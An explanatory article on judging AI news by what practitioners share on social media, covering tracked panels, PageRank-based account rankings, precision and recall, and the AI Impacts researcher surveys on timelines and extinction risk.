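# Expert attention on social media as a guide to AI developments: reliability, selection bias and comparison with expert surveys

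## What expert attention is and what it is used for

Expert attention is what a chosen set of practitioners (people who build or study AI systems for a living) post, share, reply to or follow on social media, when someone treats that activity as a sign of importance. Many people use it informally to keep up with AI, following a few dozen researchers and engineers and taking whatever they share to be the news. Since 2026, some services have done this automatically, monitoring a fixed list of accounts, called a tracked panel, and ranking AI news by the activity of the people on it.

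Using expert attention as a guide to AI developments is fast and takes little effort, and it clearly works some of the time. It is harder to say how often, partly because "works" can mean several things.

### Where practitioners talk

Much of the public conversation takes place on X, formerly Twitter. In September 2026, Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* described model releases, research papers, demos, hiring moves and technical arguments appearing on the platform in real time, with some news breaking there before other outlets reported it.

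Researchers and technology executives were already an influential part of Twitter, now X, when Elon Musk completed his purchase of it in late 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So when companies began racing to build such systems, the people doing the work already knew one another on the platform. Others have since come for the audience. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta started posting again after leaving his account mostly idle since 2009. Researchers at Chinese laboratories use X to reach readers abroad. OpenAI bought TBPN, one of several live technology shows on the platform, for a rumoured price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These shows do not always draw as many viewers as a cable channel, but AI insiders watch them.

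Axios cautions that AI people are "a tiny subset" of X's users. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimates that X had about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026. What is popular on X is therefore a poor proxy for what interests AI practitioners. Measuring their attention requires first choosing which practitioners to follow, and the results depend on that choice.

AI experts also post on many platforms other than X. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* calls WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, an arguably essential resource for following AI in China. Companies and commentators publish there through "official accounts" that work a little like newsletters. Chinese technologists also gather on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and on Xiaohongshu, a social network known abroad as RedNote. The think tank Carnegie China found that 40.6% of the top AI researchers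 it studied worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% in 2022, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. These figures don't show where researchers post, and some of those in China are on X, but a list of accounts drawn from X alone will probably under-represent them.

### Four signals

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and set out his safety concerns in a thread. Axios reported that the post had over 100 million views. Another Anthropic employee added that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

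One could measure expert attention in this episode by counting how many other researchers shared the thread and comparing that with how many share news on an ordinary day. Sharing is the signal closest to a judgement of importance, though people also share things to mock them, to support a friend or to promote their employer.

The accounts practitioners follow are a slower signal, more about people than events. If many researchers follow an unknown account, its owner may be worth reading, but this doesn't show whether a particular post matters. Follows are mainly used to build panels. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the news site Digg used X's social graph, the web of connections between accounts, to assemble 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media. Many of those people are not practitioners in the strict sense.

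Another measure is engagement, meaning the views, likes, replies and reposts that a practitioner's post receives from anyone. The 100 million views are an example. They cannot have come mainly from AI researchers, since there are far too few of them, even allowing for repeat views. Engagement measures a general audience's interest in what an expert wrote, rather than the interest of experts. It is also easier to fake. Digg ran an open beta with user voting earlier in 2026, and automated accounts flooded it so badly that its chief executive conceded that nobody could trust the votes and comments, according to Engadget.

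The employee's 10% figure is a stated opinion, and counting its shares or views doesn't test whether it is right. Many people may repost an estimate because it alarms them. A researcher may also share papers every week for a year without saying what she expects AI to do by 2030.

### Three uses

People put these signals to three uses, and much of the disagreement about their worth comes from running the uses together.

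Monitoring means noticing important developments soon after they happen. Experts can help with this even when they misread a new paper or misjudge where it will lead, because their arguments about it will still direct an onlooker to the right paper.

A forecast is a prediction that someone can later check. Most posts don't qualify because they lack a date or an outcome. The 10% estimate comes closer because it has both. But it also implies a 90% chance that the event won't happen, so a decade without the event would count only weakly against the person who made the estimate. Judging a forecaster requires many such predictions with known results, and few people on social media leave that kind of record.

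Estimating what the field believes means estimating proportions, such as the share of AI researchers who think that current methods will reach human-level ability or that extinction is a serious possibility. Posts from a hundred researchers expressing one of these views would show that at least a hundred people hold it, but not whether they are half of the field or a small, vocal minority.

A source can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the others. A panel of thirty engineers at three leading laboratories, for example, may hear of important results before anyone else, which makes it excellent for monitoring, but its closeness to those laboratories makes it a very poor sample of the field. A properly drawn survey of researchers can establish what the field believes to within a few percentage points, but the field can be wrong. A forecaster with a fine record may get all his news a week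 late, which makes him less useful for monitoring.

Beliefs about AI can differ widely between platforms, as they did that same September. While the Anthropic posts were feeding a debate about AI's dangers in the United States, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published an essay on WeChat arguing that the most capable AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found the tone of discussion on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supportive, with commenters dismissing the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism. Chinese comment threads have the same weaknesses as English ones, so they do not measure Chinese researchers' opinion either. But an observer who estimated the field's beliefs from X that month would have reached a very different answer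 from one who used Zhihu, although both could have noticed the main model releases on time.

### What it means for a development to have mattered

To check whether practitioners noticed the right developments, we have to decide afterwards which ones were right to notice. There are at least five possible ways to decide this, and all have known faults.

Later citations are the traditional measure for research papers. They are public and easy to count, but they take a year or more to build up. Authors cite what they have heard of, so a paper may gather citations partly because well-known people shared it. Sharing then appears to predict an outcome that it helped to produce. Reviews and datasets also attract many citations because they are convenient to cite. Citations cannot measure developments that have no paper, which may include a resignation, a new chip or a product launch.

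Adoption means how many people or firms use a product or paper. It depends on price and distribution as much as on merit. If a company has to turn customers away because it is short of computing capacity, its user count understates demand. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained parameters for others to run, so much of the use happens on machines the developer cannot see. Adoption can also reflect developments that other measures miss entirely. In a 2025 post on X, the researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by telling an AI system what one wants and largely accepting the code it returns. The phrase did not make any model more capable, but Axios credits it with helping to name one of the defining trends in companies' adoption of AI.

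Measured capability is harder for popularity to distort, because a new model that solves problems its predecessors could not does so whether or not anybody posts about it. But tests cover only some abilities, developers tune their models to the well-known tests, and no test score will show that a law or a resignation mattered.

Governments and companies may care most about whether an AI development provokes a policy response, but this is also the most political measure of its importance. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched an open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and The Wire China reports that the launch "triggered a regulatory storm" in the United States. By this measure, Kimi K3 mattered a great deal. But an equally capable model from an American company might have drawn a weaker response, so we can't tell from the response alone how much of it was due to the model's capabilities.

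The last of the five is later expert judgement, which means asking knowledgeable people after a year or two which developments were important. It is the most flexible, since experts can compare the importance of a paper with that of a chip or a law. They also have hindsight, and they remember best what everyone talked about. If the judges are the same people whose posts are being tested, the check is close to circular.

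Attention can shift most of these yardsticks, which makes the Coxon thread hard to interpret. According to Axios, posts by two employees set off the whole news cycle about the dangers of scaling AI, so it is unclear whether practitioners on X spotted an important event or created one. A fair check would use more than one yardstick, all chosen before anyone looks at the results, including at least one that posts can hardly influence.

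### Counting hits and misses

Given a standard for which developments matter, we can calculate how well expert attention identifies them. In an invented example, one quarter has 1,000 developments in AI, of which 20 turn out to matter. A tracked panel flags 50 developments, including 12 of the 20 that matter.

| | Mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the panel | 12 | 38 | 50 |
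| Not flagged | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all developments that matter, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged developments that turn out to matter, 12 out of 50, or 24%. Recall is the share of developments that matter which the panel flagged, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Dividing precision by the base rate gives 12, so a flagged development is 12 times as likely to matter as one picked at random.

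Whether that is a good result depends on the reader. Three quarters of the flagged items didn't matter, and the panel missed eight developments that did. But someone who read only the flagged items would have caught most of the important developments by reading a twentieth of the news. Precision and recall are of little use separately, because improving one tends to worsen the other. Flagging all 1,000 items would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 2%, while flagging only one item, correctly, would give 100% precision but 5% recall.

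The panel's precision, the share of flagged developments that matter, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how rare important developments are. Suppose that a stricter standard leaves only 2 developments in 1,000 that matter, and that the panel still catches 60% of those and wrongly flags about 4% of the rest. It would then flag about 40 items, of which on average 1.2 would matter. Precision would fall to 3%, even though the panel had become no worse at telling which developments matter.

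Lead time is how far ahead of other sources a signal flags a development. A panel that flags a new flagship model on the day every newspaper covers it has scored a hit but told its readers nothing extra. DeepSeek is a popular example of a development that some experts noticed early. After the company released its R1 model in January 2025, alarmed investors sold shares and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that keen analysts had followed the laboratory from early on and that AI scientists around the world knew some of its methods, while people in the wider American discussion did not expect its success. Anyone listening to those analysts and scientists had real lead time. As evidence for the method, however, this example belongs in only one cell of the table, the 12. Measuring the analysts' precision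 would also require knowing how many other laboratories they followed just as closely that did not succeed.

None of these figures shows what the field believes. Finding that out requires a target population, the whole group whose views or judgement one wants to know. The Carnegie China study, for example, looked at researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It analysed 10,280 of them, about 40% of the total, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). That group is clearly defined, though it leaves out engineers who never publish. Selection bias is error that arises because the people one observes differ from the target population, as they will if confident or well-known researchers post more than others. Amplification is the extra reach that ranking, copying or promotion gives to some posts.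 Because of it, even a well-chosen list of people may give a distorted picture of what they think important.

There are three main views on how an outsider should keep track of AI. One is to watch what practitioners share, because the people closest to the work notice things first and social media feeds update hourly. Another is to survey a defined group of researchers, so that it is clear who was asked and how many declined to answer. The most sceptical view is that opinion deserves little weight, however it is collected, until someone has scored its accuracy, and that outsiders should rely on forecasters with a checked record and direct measurements of what AI systems can do.

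## The case for watching what practitioners share

The simplest reason to watch the people closest to AI research is that they find things out first. A researcher at a leading laboratory knows what her employer is training, hears from friends roughly what its competitors are doing, and reads many papers as drafts. She can't repeat most of this in public, but she knows what to expect, so she can quickly see whether a new result is a surprise. On the day a company releases a model, engineers try it on problems they know well and post about where it fails. A journalist would have to find one of these engineers, ask for her opinion and wait for the answer.

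Practitioners are also better placed than most readers to judge what they find. Suppose a company announces that its new model has doubled the previous best score on a mathematics test. Whether this matters depends on how good the test is, whether its questions could have been in the training data and how much computing power the score required. Someone who works on such models will usually consider these points before sharing the claim, though she may misjudge them. An outsider often doesn't know to consider them.

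Sharing something in public also puts an expert's reputation at risk. A researcher who enthusiastically shares a bogus result will probably hear about it from colleagues, some of whom may one day review her papers or decide whether to hire her. Clicking on a headline carries no similar risk. Concern for reputation should make experts careful about what they share, but it gives them much less reason to share everything important, since hardly anyone loses standing by failing to mention a paper. It should therefore improve precision more than recall.

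All this costs the observer nothing. Practitioners post every day for their own reasons, and anyone with an account can read along.

AI Weekly, a publisher that tracks what experts share and presents it in an attention map, argues that these shares are a better guide than readers' clicks. The argument has some force, because a click shows that a headline made someone curious, usually before they had read the article, while a share comes from a named person who works in the field and has normally at least glanced at the contents. In its recap of the second quarter of 2026, AI Weekly reported that 33 of its tracked experts had shared the most-shared link. But AI Weekly is describing its own product, and the figure shows only that its experts agreed on what to share, not that what they shared proved important. The figure is also hard to interpret without the size of the panel, since 33 people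 would be a third of a panel of 100 but only about 3% of a panel of 1,000.

Agreement among experts can be strong evidence that a development matters, even if one expert's share is weak evidence alone. In another invented example, 2% of developments matter, and each of three experts independently shares 10% of those and 1% of the rest. If exactly one of the three shares an item, the chance that it matters rises from 2% to about 14%. If two share it, the chance is 65%, and if all three do, it is 95%. But all three will share only one important development in a thousand, which is a reason to track hundreds of people. The calculation also depends on the experts deciding independently. If two of them repost whatever the third posts, three shares are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance that the item matters is only 17%.

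Many people apply the method by hand. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes following X through a list called "All" and trying to see every post on it. Before adding anyone, he reads their past posts to estimate the average quality and check for faults such as self-promotion and political advocacy. He blocks people readily, but tries not to do it mainly over disagreement, since that would distort his view of the landscape. Such a list works well for someone who already knows the field, but a newcomer doesn't know whom to put on it, and asking around tends to produce the same famous names.

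### Choosing the panel

A tracker automates the choice of whom to follow and much of the reading. Its builder starts with a small group of trusted accounts, called seed accounts. One independent project to map AI discussion on X started from six: the researchers Andrej Karpathy, Lilian Weng, Chris Olah and Eric Jang, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and the chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel. Another started from about 50 accounts that its developer picked by hand.

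The next step is to look up whom the seeds follow, which gives a much larger set of candidates. The six-seed project ranked these candidates, added the highest-ranked person to its core, looked up whom that person followed and ranked everyone again. It repeated this, leaving out organisations, until the core had about 200 accounts. By then the list had grown to around 60,000 candidates. The developer kept the top 749 and ranked those one last time.

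Following the graph outwards in this way tends to lead towards people who are merely popular. To prevent this, the fifty-seed project had a language model read up to 1,000 past posts from each account and score how much they dealt with AI, and how well. It also excluded everyone with more than 300,000 followers, on the grounds that following someone so popular reveals little about a specialist community.

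Digg relaunched as an AI news ranking in May 2026. According to Engadget, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is at the top of its list of 1,000 people, and Elon Musk and Karpathy are near him. The fifty-seed project would have excluded all three because each has far more than 300,000 followers.

### Ranking people by who follows them

Both independent projects ranked accounts with PageRank or a close relative of it. Google's founders devised PageRank for web pages, treating a link from one page to another as a kind of vote. On X, a follow takes the place of a link, and a follow from an important account counts for more than one from an obscure account. This makes importance depend on other people's importance, so the method has to work out everyone's score together:

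PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum over followers j of PR(j)/L(j)

PR(i) is the score of account i, N is the number of accounts, and L(j) is the number of accounts that j follows. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. We can picture a reader moving between accounts on X. At each step, she has an 85% chance of moving to a random account followed by the one she is viewing, and a 15% chance of jumping to a random account in the whole set. An account's score is the share of time she spends there in the long run.

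Suppose there are only three accounts. A and B both follow C, C follows A, and nobody follows B. The first term is 0.15/3, or 0.05, for each of them, which gives three equations:

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A) + PR(B))

The solution is 0.486 for C, 0.464 for A and 0.050 for B. A scores nearly as high as C despite having one follower to C's two, because A's follower is C itself, the highest-scoring account in the network, and C follows nobody else.

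A follow counts for less when it comes from someone who follows many accounts. If C also followed B, A's score would fall to 0.257 and B's would rise to the same figure. On the real platform, a user's follows divide the influence they can pass on equally, so each account gets a third of it if the user follows three accounts and almost nothing if the user follows 3,000.

Applying PageRank to follows is a sensible way to find people whom a community takes seriously, and it can produce a very different order from ranking by size. When the fifty-seed project ranked organisations separately, the start-up Thinking Machines and the NeurIPS conference both came above Meta's AI account. But people follow accounts for many reasons. A researcher may follow a rival company's chief executive because he announces products there, and PageRank counts that follow the same as one made out of admiration for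 someone's judgement.

### Seeds and the price of data

The choice of seed accounts affects the ranking because the cost of data keeps the search close to them. PageRank's formula contains no seeds, so with a complete map of who follows whom on X, a builder would get the same scores wherever he started. But such a map is expensive to assemble outside the company, because X ended most free access to its data in 2023. The developer of the six-seed project gave the cost of data as the reason for stopping at about 200 core accounts, and accepted that the resulting network was much sparser than the real one. The project's ranking of some 60,000 accounts therefore depends on whom about 200 people chose to follow.

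The three-account example shows how much missing data can change the ranking. Suppose the builder can look up whom A and B follow, but not whom C follows. The usual correction for missing follows spreads C's influence evenly over all the accounts, which gives C a score of 0.574 and A and B 0.213 each. Although nothing about A has changed, it drops from a close second to joint last.

All six seeds placed in the top 200 of the six-seed project's own ranking, with Altman first, Karpathy second and Dylan Patel the lowest of the six. Their high ranks are weak evidence that the ranking is right. The developer may have chosen good seeds, but the seeds also helped to decide who joined the core, and people tend to follow others who share their interests and who may well follow them back.

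The cut-off can also exclude useful forecasters. In the full list, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, two well-known writers on when advanced AI might arrive, ranked 123 and 194. Eli Lifland, who has worked with Kokotajlo on forecasts of AI progress, ranked 1,153, outside the 749 accounts that the project kept. Readers who care mainly about forecasts might prefer him to many of the people included. The developer conceded that the method is still a popular vote, though only among influential people, and that it misses true contrarians.

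These choices could lead two honest trackers to rank the same week's news differently, even if neither makes a calculation error. If a paper on AI safety interests only safety researchers, a panel grown from safety researchers will rank it highly, while one grown from robotics engineers may miss it. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell how much of it reflects the news and how much reflects the panel.

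### From posts to a ranking of stories

Once the panel exists, the tracker has to turn its posts into a list of stories. The easiest way is to count how many people shared each link, but practitioners often share one development through several links, such as the paper, the laboratory's announcement and a video of the system. If 12 people share the first, nine the second and six the third, a count of links shows three middling stories instead of one large one. For the same reason, the most-shared link in AI Weekly's recap may not point to the most-shared development.

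Software can merge such items by converting each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouping posts with similar embeddings. It should count each person only once per story, or a few people who post all day will dominate. If the software groups too loosely, it merges two papers on the same subject into one story, and if it groups too strictly, it leaves the announcement and the paper as separate stories.

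A tracker may then score stories by counting the people who shared them, giving more weight to sharers with a high PageRank, or favouring stories that are shared quickly. ChatAI's *Digg Returns With a New Mission* (2026) describes the new Digg as working from real-time engagement data from X. That could mean what its 1,000 people like and repost, or how the public reacts to their posts, which would not be expert attention.

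Some trackers don't count reactions. Backlist, a small service curated by Surya Dantuluri, has a language model read the posts on his X timeline and score each one for substance. It then publishes the day's best with a one-line takeaway, according to Backlist's *we've added unique user rankings*. This could find a good post that nobody has noticed, which a count of shares can't do. But it replaces the judgement of many practitioners with that of a single model, which reads only posts from people Dantuluri chose to follow.

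Language models are also unreliable at interpreting social media posts. A companion study to the fifty-seed project compared political discussion of AI on Bluesky and Truth Social, and found that GPT-5 sometimes cited a joking or sarcastic post as evidence for the opposite of what the poster meant. AI researchers joke on X too, so a tracker could easily count a sarcastic post about an overhyped paper as a recommendation.

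The fifty-seed project used a language model to sort people by opinion as well. It collected about 400,000 posts from around 740 highly ranked accounts, going back to March 2023, with a limit of 1,000 posts per account. The model summarised each person's views on AI, and the project grouped the accounts by these summaries. It ended up with five clusters:

- people who expect very capable AI within five to ten years and think that good institutions and engineering can manage its dangers
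- people who think that building superintelligence will kill everyone by default, and who want an international moratorium
- people who want to reach general AI by scaling up current methods, and who treat safety as an engineering problem to solve along the way
- people who think that openly published models make AI safer and prevent a few companies from controlling it
- people who doubt that current methods lead to general AI, and who would rather deal with the harm that existing systems do

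Most readers of AI discussion on X will recognise these camps. They are a useful guide to who is arguing with whom, but they don't show how opinion divides in the field, because the sample was built from one developer's seed accounts and the number of clusters depends partly on how he grouped the accounts. He called his subject the AI "in-group", which fairly describes what such a method finds.

The clusters could help with monitoring, though. If only people who want a moratorium share a report, they may be sharing it because it supports their case. If people who want to build faster share it too, that explanation becomes less likely, and the two groups are also less likely to have copied each other. A tracker that counted camps as well as people would come closer to the independence between experts that the earlier calculation assumed. A report that both camps share may still be unimportant,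 since they may share it only to argue about it.

### Whether highly ranked people post better material

The developer of the six-seed project wanted to find people who were worth reading but not yet famous. He gave each account a "discovery score":

discovery score = (749 − rank) / log₂(followers)

An account's score rises when it ranks higher among the core and falls when it has more followers. One OpenAI employee ranked 111th with 12,275 followers, which gives a score of about 47. With a million followers and the same rank, the score would be 32.

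The formula penalizes fame less than its name suggests, because the logarithm grows slowly. An account in the top position, which the project numbered 0, would score 34 even with four million followers. One ranked 450 with only 1,000 followers would score 30, so the more famous person would count as the better discovery. The score works best for comparing accounts of similar rank.

The developer then checked whether rank or discovery score was related to the quality of people's posts. He gave a version of Google's Gemini model the 20 most recent posts from each person and asked it to rate how much "signal" they contained. Novel ideas and informed comment on new developments counted as signal, but so did lasting wisdom, beautiful stories about humanity and jokes that were actually funny. He told the model to penalise emotional manipulation and overselling. Neither rank nor discovery score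 appeared to correlate with the model's rating.

This result gives some reason to doubt that a high rank indicates quality, but it is weak evidence that rank is useless. The ratings varied from one run to the next, and random error makes any real correlation harder to detect. The developer thought the ratings might be close to random, although those he spot-checked, including Karpathy's and Altman's, seemed about right to him. Twenty posts is also a small sample of anyone's work. The comparison covered only accounts in the top 749 out of about 60,000, so it could not show whether they posted better material than the accounts ranked below them.

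The rating also measured something different from what monitoring requires. A researcher who posts only links to the week's most important papers might get a poor rating for originality and still be an excellent person to track. And some of the most prominent people can't write freely. Altman, for example, has products to promote, so his posts may be uninteresting even when they contain important announcements.

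### Testing a tracker

A more direct check would be to fix a tracker's rules, apply them to past events and count how many important developments it would have flagged. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a back-test of Digg's ranking, AI Weekly's map or either of the independent projects. The case for these trackers therefore rests on the argument about practitioners' knowledge and on individual successes, such as that of the analysts who followed DeepSeek early.

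Some of the closest evidence comes from the original Digg, where users submitted links and voted on them. In *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News*, Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg (2010) tried to predict from early votes how popular a story would become. A story might collect votes because users found it interesting or because the site displayed it prominently. Lerman and Hogg accounted for this difference by modeling how users found and voted on stories, and their model predicted popularity better than simply extrapolating from the early votes.

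Early reactions can therefore help predict later ones, particularly if we know how a site displays its stories. That is encouraging for a service that wants to identify topics people will soon be discussing. But the study measured popularity on Digg, so we can't conclude from it that early votes picked out important news. The voters were also ordinary Digg users, and experts might do better or worse.

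The old Digg published a list of its top users. In February 2007 the programmer Simon Willison noted that the site was going to drop the list, and remarked on how much such a simple feature can affect people's behaviour. The new Digg ranks people in public again. If practitioners come to care about their rank, some will post to improve it, and a tracker that did well on posts that predate it may do worse on later ones.

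A back-test would also have to avoid choosing its panel with hindsight. If someone checked whether the fifty-seed project's accounts had picked out the important developments of 2023 in their posts that year, the accounts would probably do well, because some of them gained their followers by being right in 2023, and people who were wrong may never have made the list. A fair test would have to build its panel from follow data saved before the events.

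## The case for surveying a defined group of researchers

Two trackers built in good faith may rank the same week's news differently because their builders started from different accounts. People who prefer surveys try to remove that choice, or at least make it visible. They name a target population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year, and then obtain a sampling frame, the list from which they draw their invitees. A critic can object to whom the choice of conferences leaves out. Most readers can't do this for a panel grown from the accounts one developer follows, because they don't know who is on it.

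A surveyor can also choose the topic, ask everyone in the group the same question in the same words, and repeat it two years later to see whether opinion has changed. Someone reading posts cannot learn the views of researchers who did not post about the topic.

Survey answers are usually private. A researcher who thinks that her employer's product is dangerous, or that a famous colleague's fears are silly, may have good reasons to keep quiet on X. In a confidential survey she can say so without risking her career. The drawback is that a careless answer won't harm her reputation either, as it could in a public post.

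A surveyor can also count the people who didn't answer. With a response rate of 10%, non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't, could be large, but readers can use the rate to judge how large. A tracker's count of shares comes with no such figure, although most of the field was never on its panel.

These advantages all help with one of the three uses, estimating what the field believes. They help much less with monitoring, because a questionnaire takes weeks or months to run.

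### How AI Impacts runs its survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 survey as an example. For that survey, her team looked for contact details for everyone who had published at any of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team wrote individually to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The first two surveys had used only NeurIPS and ICML.

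The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. If the topic had been whether AI will end civilisation, people who already worried about that would have been more likely to reply, and their answers would have made researchers as a whole look more worried than they are.

The team announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents, typically $50 each. The reminders seem to matter a great deal. In 2022, 8% or 9% of recipients replied to the initial invitation, whereas the team gets replies from about 17% after several reminders. Paying more may not help. When a critic suggested offering $100 to a smaller random sample, a team member said that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied.

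Before sending out the survey, the team asks test respondents to think aloud as they take it, which shows where people misread a question. It then gives most questions to only a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. This lets the team ask about more subjects without making the survey longer, and also lets it test how wording affects answers. If two random groups answer different wordings of the same question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible.

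The survey gave separate groups of researchers different versions of a question about human extinction. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. A third answered the first question for only the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the probability can't be higher than for the first question, yet the median was twice as high. All three wordings produced a median of at least 5%, but the inconsistency shows that respondents don't hold their numbers very firmly.

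After a survey, the team uses public information to compare people who responded with people who didn't. For the first survey, which had a 21% response rate, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

### The 2024 survey

The most recent survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

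One of the main questions concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. In the 2016 survey, researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

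In its earlier surveys, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. If 2042 was calculated the same way, it isn't necessarily the year by which half of researchers expect HLMI. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the collective date is 2042, but two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then.

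The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% in 2024, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread raised the question of whether such fears are common in the field or limited to a few loud insiders, but could not settle it. If non-respondents don't hold very different views, these survey results are good evidence that the researchers who take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe on roughly the scale of extinction aren't a small minority. The results don't confirm his colleague's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because the survey question also included permanent disempowerment and two of its three versions had no deadline.

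The respondents were divided on the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Someone who followed only the more dramatic arguments on X might have expected a less even split.

### Two questions, two very different dates

The survey's most serious fault as a guide to timing is that two similar-sounding questions get very different answers. Besides asking about HLMI, AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. In 2024, the 50% date for that was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI.

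Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that qualify as HLMI should be able to do every job too, so the second date should be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and framing may account for part of it. Perhaps "every task" sounds like an abstract statement about technology, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers.

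In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts called its HLMI date a "complicated aggregate forecast" and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about full automation biased it. Most people who quote the survey still mention only the earlier date. A fairer summary would be that researchers gave 2042 or 2098, depending on how they were asked.

Trends in the answers are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts keeps the wording of its questions nearly constant. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for full automation moved from 2116 to 2098. Both changes suggest that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, although the two 2024 dates are still 56 years apart.

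Wording may affect estimates of risk even more. Grace cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were roughly a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, only one study has found this effect. She adds that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't show which form of the question better captures what people believe.

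Grace says one of the survey's main weaknesses is that the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers several outcomes, and that few respondents may be thinking of literal extinction. Headlines that mention only extinction therefore overstate what the survey found.

### Old answers and missing companies

The 2024 survey results were about 21 months old when they appeared. The respondents had answered before DeepSeek released its R1 model and before Karpathy coined "vibe coding". In July 2025, a forum user called AlexChalk asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for more recent surveys. Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they took another 14 months to appear.

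A survey needn't take so long. AI Impacts collected the 2023 answers in October of that year and posted *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) in early January. But even that delay matters when opinion is changing quickly. The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier in the 14 months between those two surveys. Nobody knows whether it kept moving at that rate, but if it did, it would have moved about another seven years by the time the 2024 results came out.

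The sampling frame also has a gap. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies, those building the most advanced models, are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers are the most likely to know about unreleased systems, and trackers on X pay particular attention to them, so expert attention covers this group better than the survey does.

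Other critics think that the frame is too wide. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert, let alone have relevant expertise. Another replied that AI Impacts meant to survey machine-learning researchers and had never claimed that they were experts on risk. Both have a point, since publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't qualify someone to predict the 2040s, but it does make them part of the field whose beliefs the survey is meant to measure.

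### The people who did not answer

In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions gave at least 10%. The margin of error from chance alone is only about 2.5 percentage points either way, but it applies only if the respondents were a random sample of the researchers invited. They chose to answer, and about nine in ten invitees didn't. At the extremes, the share among everyone invited could be as low as 5% if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, or as high as 95% if every one would have given at least 10%.

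Neither extreme is plausible, but we can ask how different non-respondents would have to be from respondents to change the conclusion. If 51% of respondents hold a view, the true share would be 25% only if about 22% of non-respondents held it. That would be a very large difference between people who had published at the same venues and received the same vague email. Such a difference could still exist if many researchers consider the subject a waste of time and recognise the survey when they see it.

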